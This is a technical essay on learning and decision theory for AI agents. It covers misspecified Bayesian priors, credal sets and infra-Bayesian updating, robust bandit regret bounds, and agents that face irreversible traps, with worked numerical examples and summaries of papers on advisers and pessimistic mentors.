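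Games between learners have the same problem. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some known class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may be too complicated to belong to it. If Alice uses such a strategy, none of Bob's hypotheses is true. Two copies of AIXI face this problem when they play each other, because AIXI considers only computable environments and is not computable itself. Researchers have built classes that avoid the problem by giving every agent access to the same idealised device, a reflective oracle, but Kosoy objects that the agents must agree on the device in advance.

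A forecaster whose hypotheses are all wrong may still do reasonably well. Suppose she assumes that a coin has a fixed unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. After k heads in n tosses, she gives the next head a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2). If the coin alternates between heads and tails, her forecast settles near one half, the best forecast that any of her hypotheses can give. But suppose the coin gives one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After 31 tosses she has seen 21 heads and gives another head a probability of 22/33, or two thirds. The next 32 tosses are all tails. She favours the wrong side at the start of each new block, and each time she takes longer to correct the mistake.

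### A wrong model that produces its own data

An agent that acts has a further difficulty, because its actions determine which of its false hypotheses looks best. Suppose a shop can charge 2 or 10 for a product. On average it sells 34 units a day at the low price and 2 at the high price, so the low price brings in 68 and the high price only 20. The shop considers two hypotheses about demand:

| | Sales at 2 | Sales at 10 | Revenue at 2 | Revenue at 10 |
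|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 34 | 2 | 68 | 20 |
| Hypothesis A | 34 | 10 | 68 | 100 |
| Hypothesis B | 30 | 2 | 60 | 20 |

When the shop charges 2, its sales match A, so it becomes more confident in A and raises the price. At 10, its sales match B, so it becomes more confident in B and lowers the price. Sales vary randomly from day to day, so the shop never rules out either hypothesis, and the cycle never ends. The economist Yaw Nyarko published a result of this kind in 1991.

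If the random variation is normally distributed and the same size at both prices, the evidence from one day is proportional to the squared gap between the two predictions. That is 16 at the low price and 64 at the high price, so one day at 10 cancels the evidence from four days at 2. The shop therefore charges too much on one day in five and averages 58.4 a day instead of 68. It already sees plenty of sales at both prices, so it needs a new hypothesis rather than more exploration.

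In 2016 Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo gave a general account of such cases. Robert Berk had shown in 1966 that a Bayesian forecaster whose hypotheses are all false comes to believe the ones closest to the truth, those that make the data least improbable on average. For an agent that acts, the closest hypothesis depends on what it does. Esponda and Pouzo define a *Berk–Nash equilibrium* as behaviour that is optimal under some belief that gives weight only to the hypotheses closest to the truth on the data the behaviour produces. They showed that, under certain conditions, if behaviour settles down, it settles on such an equilibrium. In its equilibrium, the shop charges 2 on four days in five. A and B fit the resulting data equally well, and the shop is indifferent between the two prices when it gives A a probability of 5/9.

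### Omega chooses the question

In a thought experiment from the infra-Bayesian literature, an opponent called Omega can predict the agent, Bob. Omega has two yes-or-no questions. The answer to each is yes with probability one half, independently of the other. Omega asks Bob one of the questions. Bob can bet on yes or no, or refuse to bet. He gains 1.1 if he is right and loses 1 if he is wrong.

Bob is a Bayesian who believes that his answer has no effect on the truth or on which question he gets. He expects to gain 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.05, so he bets. But Omega knows both answers and can predict what Bob will say to each question. Bob would be right about both only a quarter of the time. Otherwise, Omega picks a question that he will get wrong. His average result is

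0.25 × 1.1 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.475

Suspecting Omega's motives doesn't by itself help Bob. Once he has heard the question, he must assign a probability of at least one half to either yes or no. As long as he thinks his answer played no part in Omega's choice, he expects to gain at least 0.05 by betting on the more likely answer.

Some infra-Bayesians call this a Dutch book, but Bob's beliefs are consistent, though false, and his loss is not certain. He wins 1.1 whenever he would have been right about both questions, and he has about a 1.4 per cent chance of being ahead after 20 rounds. Omega also knows the answers, whereas an ordinary bookmaker needs to know only the agent's probabilities.

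A Bayesian has several replies. Bob could include the hypothesis that Omega predicts him and picks the question accordingly. He would then expect to lose and would refuse the bet. This hypothesis is not an environment as defined earlier, because the question depends on Bob's policy and not just on his past actions, but a joint prior over actions and observations can express it. Bob could also treat winning a bet as a coin flip with unknown bias and estimate that bias from his record. He would stop betting once his estimated chance of winning fell below 1/2.1, or about 0.476. Or he could let a coin toss decide his bet after he hears the question. If Omega can't predict the coin, Bob is right half the time and gains 0.05 per round on average.

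An infra-Bayesian agent can leave Omega's rule for choosing the question unspecified. Ingrid, Bob's infra-Bayesian counterpart, does this. Her set of priors contains every distribution in which the two answers are fair and independent, however Omega chooses the question. If she plans to bet on both questions, her expected result under the worst of these distributions is −0.475. Refusing gives her zero under all of them, so she refuses. She didn't need to know how Omega chooses, whereas Bob needed either a hypothesis that covered Omega's rule or enough losses to learn from.

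### Ellsberg's urn

Economists had studied sets of priors for decades for another reason. Daniel Ellsberg proposed a choice in 1961 that involves an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and each bet pays 1 on the colours named:

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Lowest expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
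| Black | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |

Many people prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, and also prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". No single prior can explain both choices, because the first requires the probability of black to be below one third and the second requires it to be above one third. The choices also violate the sure-thing principle (P2), because the two bets in each pair pay the same if the ball is yellow.

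A set of priors explains both choices. Suppose the set contains every prior that gives red a probability of 1/3 and black a probability b from 0 to 2/3. A person who ranks bets by their lowest expected payoff over this set, shown in the last column, makes Ellsberg's choices. A closed convex set of priors is called a *credal set*. The person assigns no probabilities to the possibilities within the set, and this kind of uncertainty is often called *Knightian*, after the economist Frank Knight.

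In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived this rule from axioms. Their acts lead to lotteries, so that mixing two acts in equal parts is like letting a fair coin decide between them. In plain words, the axioms are:

1. The person can compare any two acts, and the comparisons are transitive.
2. Mixing two acts with the same *sure* payoff, in the same proportions, does not reverse the preference between them.
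3. Small enough changes in the mixing proportions do not overturn a strict preference.
4. An act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall.
5. If two acts are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.
6. The person is not indifferent between all acts.

The second axiom replaces independence, which requires a preference between two acts to survive mixing both with any third act. The urn shows why someone might limit this requirement. Red is better than black, because their lowest expected payoffs are 1/3 and 0. But if we mix each in equal parts with the bet on yellow, red and yellow guarantee an expected payoff of only 1/6, while black and yellow guarantee 1/3. The preference reverses because yellow hedges black, gaining whatever black loses. The second axiom still holds because it covers only mixing with a sure payoff, which can't hedge anything.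 Under the fifth axiom, uncertainty aversion, hedging between two equally good acts is never worse than choosing either alone.

The proof uses the same geometry as the derivation of a single prior. With payoffs already measured in utility, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Let I(f) be the sure payoff that the person considers exactly as good as act f.
2. By the second axiom, adding a constant to every payoff of f adds that constant to I(f), and doubling every payoff doubles I(f).
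3. Take two acts f and g, and add a constant to one so that they become equally good. By the fifth axiom, their mixture is at least as good as either. Removing the constant again gives I(½f + ½g) ≥ ½I(f) + ½I(g).
4. A function with these properties is the lowest of all the flat surfaces that lie on or above it. Each surface is a weighted sum Σ p_i f_i. The fourth axiom makes the weights non-negative, and step 2 makes them add up to one, so each is a probability distribution.

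The result is

I(f) = min over p in P of Σ p_i f_i

which is the mirror image of optimistic choice from a set. The theorem keeps completeness, so the person must still rank bets that nobody could ever settle. It also doesn't require P to contain more than one prior, since an ordinary expected-utility maximiser satisfies all six axioms.

### Learning that the ball is not yellow

A problem with this rule is that new evidence can reverse the agent's preferences. Suppose someone draws a ball and says that it is not yellow. The obvious way to update a set of priors is to apply Bayes' rule to each one. The probability of red then becomes (1/3)/(1/3 + b), which ranges from 1/3 to 1, and the probability of black ranges from 0 to 2/3. The lowest expected payoff is now 1/3 for the bet on "red or yellow" and 0 for the bet on "black or yellow". Before learning that the ball was not yellow, the agent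 ranked the two bets the other way round.

The reversal can leave the agent with less money than if it had refused to trade, whatever the ball's colour. Suppose it starts with a ticket on "red or yellow". It pays 0.3 to exchange this for a ticket on "black or yellow", because 2/3 − 0.3 is more than 1/3. If it then hears that the ball is not yellow, it pays another 0.3 to exchange the ticket back, because 1/3 − 0.3 is more than 0. It now has its original ticket and has lost 0.6. If the ball is yellow, both tickets pay 1, so it has lost the 0.3 it paid for the first exchange.

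With a single prior, Bayes' rule prevents such reversals. Worst-case choice allows them because the worst prior may change after the news. Before the news, the priors under which black is rare made "black or yellow" no worse, since fewer black balls meant more yellow ones. Once the news rules out yellow, "black or yellow" wins only if the ball is black, so those priors do make it worse.

### Restricting the set, or keeping the other branch

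In 2003 Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed allowing only sets of priors that they call *rectangular*. In a rectangular set, combining one prior's probability for the evidence with another prior's conditional probabilities given that evidence always produces a prior that is also in the set. An agent that updates each prior in such a set never reverses a plan.

If we make the urn's set rectangular, the probability m of "not yellow" and the probability r of red given "not yellow" can each be anything from 1/3 to 1, in any combination. The probability of red is m × r, so it can be anything from 1/9 to 1. The lowest expected payoff is then 0 for "black or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow", both before and after the news. The agent is consistent, but only because it has given up Ellsberg's second choice and the knowledge that exactly a third of the balls are red.

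Kosoy and Appel's framework keeps the original set and changes the update. Each member of the set has two parts, a weighted probability distribution and a constant. It gives a payoff function f the value

λ E[f] + c

When evidence arrives, the agent keeps the part of the distribution that agrees with the evidence, without scaling it back up. It then adds to c the expected payoff its plan would have earned in the branches that did not occur. Kosoy explains on AXRP that the constant represents expected utility in those other branches, and the multiplier represents the initial probability of the current branch.

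In the urn, a prior with probability b for black becomes a weight of 1/3 on red, a weight of b on black, and a constant of 2/3 − b, because the agent would have received 1 if the ball had been yellow. Its two options are then worth:

- Red: 1/3 + (2/3 − b) = 1 − b, which is lowest at b = 2/3, where it is 1/3.
- Black: b + (2/3 − b) = 2/3, whatever b is.

The agent still prefers black, as it planned, and turns down the second exchange. If both tickets paid nothing on yellow, the constant would be zero, the worst cases would be 1/3 for red and 0 for black, and the agent would prefer red both before and after the news. So its choice after "not yellow" depends on what it would have received if the ball had been yellow, which means it gives up consequentialism. If the set contains only one prior, the constant is the same for every option, and the agent ranks its options as Bayes' rule would.

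An infra-Bayesian agent can also have a prior over several hypotheses, each of which is a set. For example, one hypothesis might be that every even-numbered bit in a sequence is 0, with no restriction on the odd-numbered bits. The agent finds the worst expected reward in each set and then averages these values, weighted by the prior.

One objection is that a Bayesian could put a prior over the set and average. Kosoy answers that any such average also makes definite predictions about the odd-numbered bits, and that an agent with limited computing power can only use fairly simple averages. If the odd-numbered bits are more complex than any average the agent can use, the Bayesian has given probability one to something false.

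Having no true hypothesis doesn't always do harm. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* cites a 2011 proof by Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane that Solomonoff's mixture learns to predict the even bits even if no program could compute the odd ones. It is an open question whether this still holds when the even bits are only probably 0. Solomonoff's mixture can't be computed either, so the theorem doesn't resolve Kosoy's point about agents with limited computing power.

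The essay also describes a Bayesian agent misled by a false hypothesis for much of its life. The agent's actions don't affect its observations, but the observations spell out messages in Morse code, which promise a later reward if the agent accepts a loss now. When the reward fails to arrive, a new message contains an apology and another promise. If the prior gives enough weight to "the next promise is true" and almost none to other explanations of the code, the agent keeps accepting losses. The prior is contrived, and the essay suggests that a similar one could also mislead an infra-Bayesian agent.

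### Robust bandits

To show that an agent with such hypotheses can learn, researchers have to decide what counts as success when an adversary controls part of the world. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, does this for a generalised slot-machine problem, which later papers call *robust bandits*. Each hypothesis h assigns a credal set h(x) to every action, or arm, x. The adversary first picks a true hypothesis h* from a known list and does not reveal it. In each of T rounds:

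1. The learner picks an arm x.
2. The adversary picks any distribution in h*(x).
3. The learner sees an outcome from that distribution and receives a reward, which is a known function of the arm and the outcome.

Let V* be the highest expected reward per round that any arm guarantees under h*, whatever the adversary does. The learner's regret is

R_T = T V* − E[total reward over T rounds]

Suppose the true hypothesis allows one machine to pay between 0.3 and 0.7 on average and another to pay between 0.4 and 0.8. The second guarantees more, so V* is 0.4. A learner that averages 0.4 has no regret, even if the first machine was paying 0.7. The earlier theorems about asymptotic optimality used a much higher standard, the best attainable value. The two standards are the same if every credal set contains a single distribution.

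Kosoy showed in 2025 that for a large class of these problems, regret grows in proportion to √T, apart from logarithmic factors. The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks like 1/√T, so a hundred times as many rounds reduce it to about a tenth. The result covers infinitely many arms. With finitely many, existing algorithms for *adversarial bandits* are enough, because they earn nearly as much as the best single arm would have, and the arm that guarantees V* would have earned at least V* per round.

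The 2025 result didn't show how to compute the learner's choices efficiently. Kosoy and Pathak show how for a special case in which the arms and the outcomes each form a ball in Euclidean space and the reward is linear. A hypothesis is a set of linear equations that link the arm to the average outcome. For example, it might fix the total number of eggs and loaves a shop sells at each price, but let the adversary choose how many of each. Kosoy and Pathak also assume that the solutions of the equations don't merely touch the edge of the outcome ball.

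A simple version of their learner works like this:

1. It keeps a region of the combinations of arm and average outcome that it currently treats as possible. The region starts out very small.
2. For each arm, it finds the lowest reward among the outcomes in the region, and it picks the arm for which this is highest. If an arm has no outcome in the region, it picks that arm instead.
3. It plays the arm for a block of n rounds and averages the outcomes.
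4. If the average lies outside the region, it enlarges the region to include it.

Each enlargement increases the region's volume by at least a constant factor, so only about log n of them can occur. A block that leads to an enlargement may add up to n to the regret, and any other block adds about √n. The best block length gives regret of about T^(2/3). The learner can improve on this by ending a block as soon as the outcomes look wrong and replacing the region's hard edge with a gradual penalty. Regret then grows roughly as √T, and no learner can do better apart from logarithmic factors. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the regret is about 1,000 instead of 10,000. Kosoy and Pathak credit the AI model GPT-6 Astra with developing this improvement from their notes.

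The learner is pessimistic within a hypothesis but optimistic across hypotheses. It assumes the adversary will choose the worst outcome in the region. But the region starts too small, so its worst outcome is usually better than the true worst case. The learner therefore overrates the arms it knows little about, and discovers this by playing them.

It needs this optimism because pessimism across hypotheses would stop it from exploring. The gambler, for example, has a safe machine that pays 0.6 and an uncertain one that either always pays 1 or always pays nothing. If she puts both possibilities into one set and plans for the worst, she assumes that each trial of the uncertain machine would lose her 0.6, so she never tries it, however many rounds she has. She tries it at once if she instead treats the possibilities as separate hypotheses and acts on the more hopeful one. An infra-Bayesian agent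 with a prior over hypotheses averages across them, so it can stop exploring too soon for the same reasons as an ordinary Bayesian.

### How quickly the computation becomes hard

Small changes to the problem make it NP-hard, which means that no efficient algorithm exists unless one exists for a huge family of problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable. Kosoy and Pathak prove this in three cases:

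- The outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball. A simplex is the shape that all probability distributions over a finite list make, so this is not an exotic case.
- The arms form a general region with flat faces.
- The equations in the hypotheses have a slightly more complicated form.

In all three, even an agent that knew the true hypothesis could not efficiently find the arm with the best guarantee. In another, constructed case, an agent that knew the true hypothesis could find that arm easily, but learning is still hard.

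Limited computing power was the reason for giving up realizability, so a framework for agents smaller than their worlds is of little use to them if its own calculations are too large. There is now one efficient learner with a proven guarantee for a wide class of linear problems, but it covers only bandits, where one round's choice doesn't limit the next. Appel and Kosoy have proved regret bounds for some reinforcement learning problems with a finite number of states, but have not shown that an efficient algorithm can achieve them.

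### Small experiments

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents a working infra-Bayesian agent for small problems without lasting states. When its set contained only one distribution, the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four slot-machine tests, as it should.

They then used two machines whose chances of paying could change at every step, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always played the second, whose chance of paying never falls below 0.4. Each Bayesian agent was certain of one extreme combination of chances, and some of those priors favour the first machine. At worst, the infra-Bayesian agent falls 0.3 per step behind the better machine, and a Bayesian agent that chose the first falls 0.5 behind. But the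 paper acknowledges that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the allowed combinations would also have picked the second machine, so the result is evidence against badly chosen priors more than against Bayesian agents in general.

A third test used Newcomb's problem. The open box held 1, and the closed box held 10 if the predictor expected the agent to take only the closed box. Taking only the closed box is better if the predictor is right more than 55 per cent of the time, and the agent switched to that choice at that accuracy. It knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn.

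The most informative test had a trap. One of two machines paid 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the better machine also had some chance of costing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent used ordinary probabilities for which machine was which, but assigned none to whether the world was risky. The table gives the median total regret and the share of runs with a catastrophe:

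| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

Thompson sampling with the wrong prior did almost as badly as the misled Bayesian, with a median regret of 595.2. So the infra-Bayesian agent avoids disaster when a Bayesian would be badly wrong about the risk, and it matches a Bayesian who is right about it. But when the world is nearly always safe, its median regret is about a hundred times as high.

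A designer choosing between the last two kinds of agent could compare their medians. The infra-Bayesian agent's median is better by 600 if most worlds are risky and worse by 39.2 if most are safe. By this rough measure, it is the better choice if the probability that most worlds are risky is above about 6 per cent. This method requires the designer to assign a probability when deciding whether to use an agent that does without one. Aryal and colleagues also note that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to time, so it doesn't achieve the √T rate that theory allows for robust bandits. This is partly because they compare the agent with the best policy for someone who knows the true world, not with the best guarantee.

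### AIXI's missing probability

AIXI's prior contains something like a credal set. Its mixture includes programs that stop producing output, and no algorithm can identify and remove them all, so the probabilities it gives to the next observation can add up to less than one. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare two interpretations of the missing probability. It could be the probability that the agent dies and receives nothing more, or it could represent ignorance, in which case the agent should consider every way of distributing it over possible futures.

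Suppose an agent is about to receive its last reward, and its mixture assigns probability 0.5 to a reward of 1 and 0.3 to a reward of 0, leaving 0.2 unassigned. If the missing 0.2 is the probability of death, the expected reward is 0.5. If it represents ignorance, the expected reward could be anything from 0.5 to 0.7, so the worst case is also 0.5. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the death reading and the worst case under ignorance give the same value in general if rewards are never negative and can be zero, because the worst future then has no reward. An ordinary AIXI with such rewards therefore already makes a worst-case choice over a credal set.

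With other rewards, the readings can lead to different actions, and planning for the worst can be less cautious than expecting to die. In an example from their paper, action 1 always gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a one-half chance each time of ending the predictions before the reward arrives. The reward at step t is weighted by 2^(−t), so always taking action 1 is worth 1. If the end of the predictions means death, always taking action 2 is worth only 2/3. If it means ignorance, the worst that can follow is a reward of 1 at every step, the lowest reward in this environment. Action 2 is then worth 4/3, so the worst-case agent takes it.

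The worst-case reading has a technical advantage, because an algorithm can approximate the resulting values from below for a wider range of goals. But Wyeth and Hutter say that treating the missing probability as ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism. They suggest it might be better to look for a principled way to rescale the probabilities to add up to one.

### What a worst-case guarantee leaves out

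*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* concludes that the general guarantees for infra-Bayesian learners are still "pretty weak". The main problem it raises is that an agent can have low regret under every hypothesis it holds and yet behave absurdly in a world that none of those hypotheses describes well.

For example, suppose an agent loses 1 on each day it touches a hot stove and 3 on each day of bad weather, and the stove has no effect on the weather. The agent's policy is to avoid the stove unless the weather is bad on every day whose number is *square-free* (not divisible by any square above 1, such as 4 or 9) and good on all other days. About 60.8 per cent of numbers are square-free, so if this pattern occurs, the agent loses an average of 0.608 × 3 + 1, or about 2.82, per day.

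If the agent's only hypothesis leaves the weather entirely to an adversary, the policy has no regret. The adversary could make the weather bad every day, and the agent would lose 3 per day whatever it did about the stove. A weather pattern that makes it lose 2.82 per day is no worse than this worst case. So a low-regret agent may touch the stove every day in a world with that weather.

A better hypothesis excludes this policy. Suppose the agent also considers the hypothesis that the weather is good on every day divisible by 4 or 9. An adversary who obeys this rule can make the weather bad on at most two thirds of days, so an agent that avoids the stove loses at most 2 per day. The foolish policy can still lose 2.82, because the square-free pattern also obeys the rule, so its regret is about 0.82 per day. This works even though the hypothesis only approximates the pattern. The essay considers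 this a real advantage over ordinary learning theory, in which a hypothesis has to predict the weather in full. It also says that nobody knows how detailed the hypotheses would need to be for the real world, or whether they would fit in an agent.

One suggested fix is a hypothesis that limits the average harm from everything the agent doesn't model, but it is hard to choose the period to average over. If the period is a fixed number of days, longer and longer runs of good and bad weather will violate the limit. If it is the agent's whole discounted life, the hypothesis depends on γ. The agent might then have to spend a large part of its life testing the hypothesis, and the usual definition of learning, which is based on how well an agent does as γ approaches 1, no longer works.

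In the comments on the essay, a defender of the framework says that an agent may touch the stove because it is exploring, and that people who experimented with chemicals may once have looked just as foolish. Another commenter, defending the essay, answers that this agent has already burned its hand many times and changes its behaviour only because of the weather. The framework's defender agrees that a low-regret guarantee does not rule this out, but argues that natural algorithms would not do it. An optimistic learner follows the best policy for some plausible hypothesis, so it would touch the stove only if doing so might help under some plausible hypothesis.

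This is a good defence of particular algorithms, but the defender concedes in making it that foolish algorithms also satisfy the guarantee. The defender proposed a stronger requirement, that the agent's policy should converge to one that stays optimal when a little noise is added to the true hypothesis. But two hypotheses can both be true if one is a more detailed version of the other, and sometimes no policy is optimal for both. The defender withdrew the proposal in that form and suggested that an agent with a rich enough prior may never be able to stop testing the stove, because the prior will always include some hypothesis under which touching it does some good elsewhere.

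## Actions that cannot be undone

The agent with the hot stove loses a little at each touch and can stop at any time. Some actions cannot be undone, and an agent that tries one to learn its effects learns too late to avoid them. It has to rely instead on its prior beliefs or on someone it can ask.

### Heaven and hell

Hutter described the simplest case in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. An agent has two actions, pictured here as a left and a right door, and its first choice determines every later reward. In one environment, the left door leads to a reward of 1 at every step forever (heaven), and the right door to a reward of 0 forever (hell). In the other, the doors are swapped.

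No agent does well in both environments. Before its first choice, an agent has no evidence to distinguish them, so it opens the left door with the same probability p in each. With γ = 0.9, heaven is worth 10, so the agent's expected value is 10p in one environment and 10(1 − p) in the other. These add up to 10, so in at least one environment the agent's expected value is 5 or less, while the best policy for that environment gets 10. If the agent doesn't randomise, one of the two values is zero.

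Now suppose that the environment with heaven on the left has a weight of 0.9 and the other has 0.1:

| Agent | Value of left door | Value of right door | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian (weighted average) | 9 | 1 | Left |
| Optimist (better environment) | 10 | 10 | Either |
| Worst-case agent (worse environment) | 0 | 0 | Either |

The optimist and the worst-case agent ignore the weights here. If the reward in heaven were 1.01 behind the right door and 1 behind the left, the optimist would open the right door, although it leads to hell with probability 0.9. The worst-case agent can raise its guaranteed expected reward by choosing a door with a coin toss, provided that the environment can't depend on the toss. Its expected reward is then 5 in either environment, while the Bayesian, using the weights, expects 9. If the optimist and the worst-case agent instead held a set of priors that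 gave the left door a probability between 0.8 and 0.95 of leading to heaven, both would open it.

### Optimal after the disaster

Once an agent is in hell, every policy has zero value, so its own policy is as good as any other from the history it has reached. Asymptotic optimality requires nothing more. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter proposes counting the choice of the wrong door as one wrong decision instead of as the loss of all later rewards. He considers this fairer because the agent had too little information to choose correctly. This is a reasonable way to assign blame, but a designer also needs to know how much reward the agent loses.

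Sunehag and Hutter make the same objection to their own kind of error bound, since an agent can become optimal by destroying itself. Suppose a gambler has ten machines, only one of which pays 1 per pull, and a lever that permanently shuts down the casino. She makes nine errors if she searches for the right machine and finds it last, but only one if she pulls the lever at once, after which no choice can be an error. With γ = 0.9, the search is worth 0.9⁹ × 10, or about 3.9, even then, while the lever is worth nothing.

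Regret measured from the first step counts the whole loss from an action that cannot be undone. But Kosoy (2019) notes in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that no algorithm can keep this regret low in every environment if some contain traps. Researchers often avoid the problem by dividing time into episodes and comparing the agent's performance in each episode only with what was still possible when the episode began. An agent can then fall into a trap and still score well, because each later episode is compared only with what the agent could achieve from inside the trap.

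### Exploring until something fatal happens

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that asymptotic optimality can be dangerous. Their main theorem concerns agents that approach the best attainable value in every computable environment with probability 1. No deterministic agent can do this, but an agent called Inq can if γ is constant, because it explores at random times.

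If such an agent keeps returning to recognisable situations in which some fixed course of action would destroy it with probability at least ε, then with probability 1 it will eventually be destroyed. It can escape this only if those situations stop occurring. Cohen and colleagues call that incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world would have to lose most of its abilities before it had no means of destroying itself. They point out that even a pen gives a person the means to do so.

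Their proof runs roughly as follows:

1. Take a one-step action in a situation that keeps recurring, and suppose that the agent takes it there only n times.
2. Imagine an environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the agent takes the action there for the (n + 1)th time, and then gives the maximum reward forever. This environment is computable, so the agent must do well in it too.
3. The agent never takes the action again, so it never notices a difference. In the imagined environment, it passes up permanent maximum reward infinitely often, which contradicts its guarantee. So it must take the action infinitely often.
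4. Repeating the argument one step at a time extends it to any computable course of action of any fixed length, including a fatal one.
5. The chance of surviving n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero. With ε = 0.01, it falls below 1 per cent after 459 attempts.

Step 3 assumes that the true environment never offers nearly maximal rewards forever, because an agent receiving such rewards would have no reason to look for more. Cohen and colleagues say that Inq, Thompson sampling and BayesExp all try everything even without this assumption. They also prove a version of the result for agents whose shortfall goes to zero only on average. This version covers dangerous situations that make up a lasting share of the agent's time.

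The theorem doesn't establish when the disaster will occur, and it applies only to agents that can't rule out any computable environment in advance. An agent that starts out certain that falls from roofs are fatal doesn't have to test this. One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, but it bothered him that he might be missing a great deal.

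AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal, but its willingness to stop exploring seems reasonable to Cohen and colleagues because some actions cannot be undone. In their example, one action always gives a reward of ½. Another gives 0 until an unknown step and 1 from then on, with an even chance that this step never comes. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and values rescaled so that a reward of 1 forever is worth 1, trying the second action immediately is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. After a failed trial at step 100, another trial is worth at most 0.46, so the Bayesian agent stops trying. It may miss a large reward, but the same reasoning also keeps it from trying actions that could do irreversible harm.

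### Assuming that mistakes are recoverable

One response is to avoid the problem by assuming that no action does lasting harm. In an ergodic process, for example, the agent can always get back to where it was. Daniil Ryabko and Hutter used a more general condition, under which the best attainable value is the same after every history that can occur. Error counts are then meaningful, because no error reduces what the agent can still achieve.

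The assumption that every mistake is recoverable suits a video game that the designer can restart. Kosoy considers it unacceptable for controlling a spacecraft or performing surgery if no simulation captures all the details that matter. Cohen and colleagues add that this assumption is unusually harmful when it is wrong. An algorithm designed for one type of random noise often does only slightly worse with another, but an algorithm that assumes it can recover from every mistake has no protection against a permanent one.

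### Ruling out disasters before being optimistic

Sunehag and Hutter suggest combining pessimism with optimism. The agent first rules out every action that would lead to disaster in at least one environment on its list. It then chooses optimistically among the remaining actions, and the earlier limits on an optimist's mistakes apply to this reduced problem.

The reduced problem may leave the agent with worse options, or none. Suppose a third door pays 0.6 forever. The agent rules out the left and right doors and gets 6, where a Bayesian with the 0.9 weight would expect 9. With only the original two doors, the agent rules out both and has to reconsider them, as Sunehag and Hutter acknowledge.

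The method is also useless for an agent with AIXI's list, because for every action there is a computable environment in which it leads to hell. The designer has to shorten the list first, which means judging which disasters are unlikely enough to leave off.

### Asking an adviser

Kosoy's agent can hand any decision to an adviser. The adviser's action affects the world as if the agent had taken it, and the agent sees both the action and the result. Kosoy chose this design because people often know which actions are dangerous but can't easily write that knowledge down as a formal prior.

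The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and how the adviser behaves in it. The agent then works like this:

1. It picks a policy by Thompson sampling.
2. Before each action, it checks every hypothesis it still holds. If the adviser would never take that action under one of them, the agent delegates the decision.
3. It updates by Bayes' rule and discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

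No agent can solve the heaven and hell problem alone, but an agent with an adviser can solve it by delegating once. The adviser avoids the left door under one hypothesis and the right door under the other, so neither door passes the check. The agent therefore delegates, and the adviser opens the correct door.

The theorem requires an adviser who never takes an action that destroys long-term value and who takes a long-term optimal action with at least some small probability in every state. In an environment without traps, an adviser who acts at random meets both conditions, so the agent can do much better than its adviser.

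Let H = 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead the agent looks. Kosoy proves that total regret grows no faster than H^(3/4) and that, with high probability, the number of delegations grows no faster than about H^(1/4). If H increases 10,000-fold, the bound on regret as a share of the maximum reward falls to a tenth, and the bound on delegations rises tenfold.

The theorem assumes that the true environment is among the hypotheses and has finitely many states and actions, and that the designer adjusts the algorithm to γ. The regret bound grows as N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses and every other constant set to 1, the bound is informative only if H is above a trillion. So the theorem shows that learning with traps is possible, but doesn't show that it is practical.

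### Pessimism with a mentor

Cohen and colleagues drop the restriction to finitely many states. Their agent, Mentee, explores only by letting a mentor act, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. If the mentor's policy is on Mentee's list and Mentee's horizon is bounded, Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor and almost stops deferring.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) adds a guarantee about catastrophes. Its agent selects environments in order of posterior weight, starting with the most probable, until their total weight exceeds a fraction β. It then follows the policy whose worst-case value across these environments is highest.

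To decide whether to defer to its mentor, the agent draws an environment and a model of the mentor from its posterior. It defers if its own worst case is zero, or if the mentor would beat that worst case in the drawn environment by more than a random margin. In the heaven and hell example, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, an agent with β = 0.95 keeps both environments and defers. An agent with β = 0.85 keeps only the likelier one and opens the left door itself.

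The agent again does at least as well as the mentor in the long run and defers with a probability that goes to zero. The safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened and that a program can recognise within certain limits on time and memory. Let w_E be the prior weight of an environment that is identical to the true one until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. The probability that the agent ever causes E before the mentor does is at most

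(1 − β) / w_E

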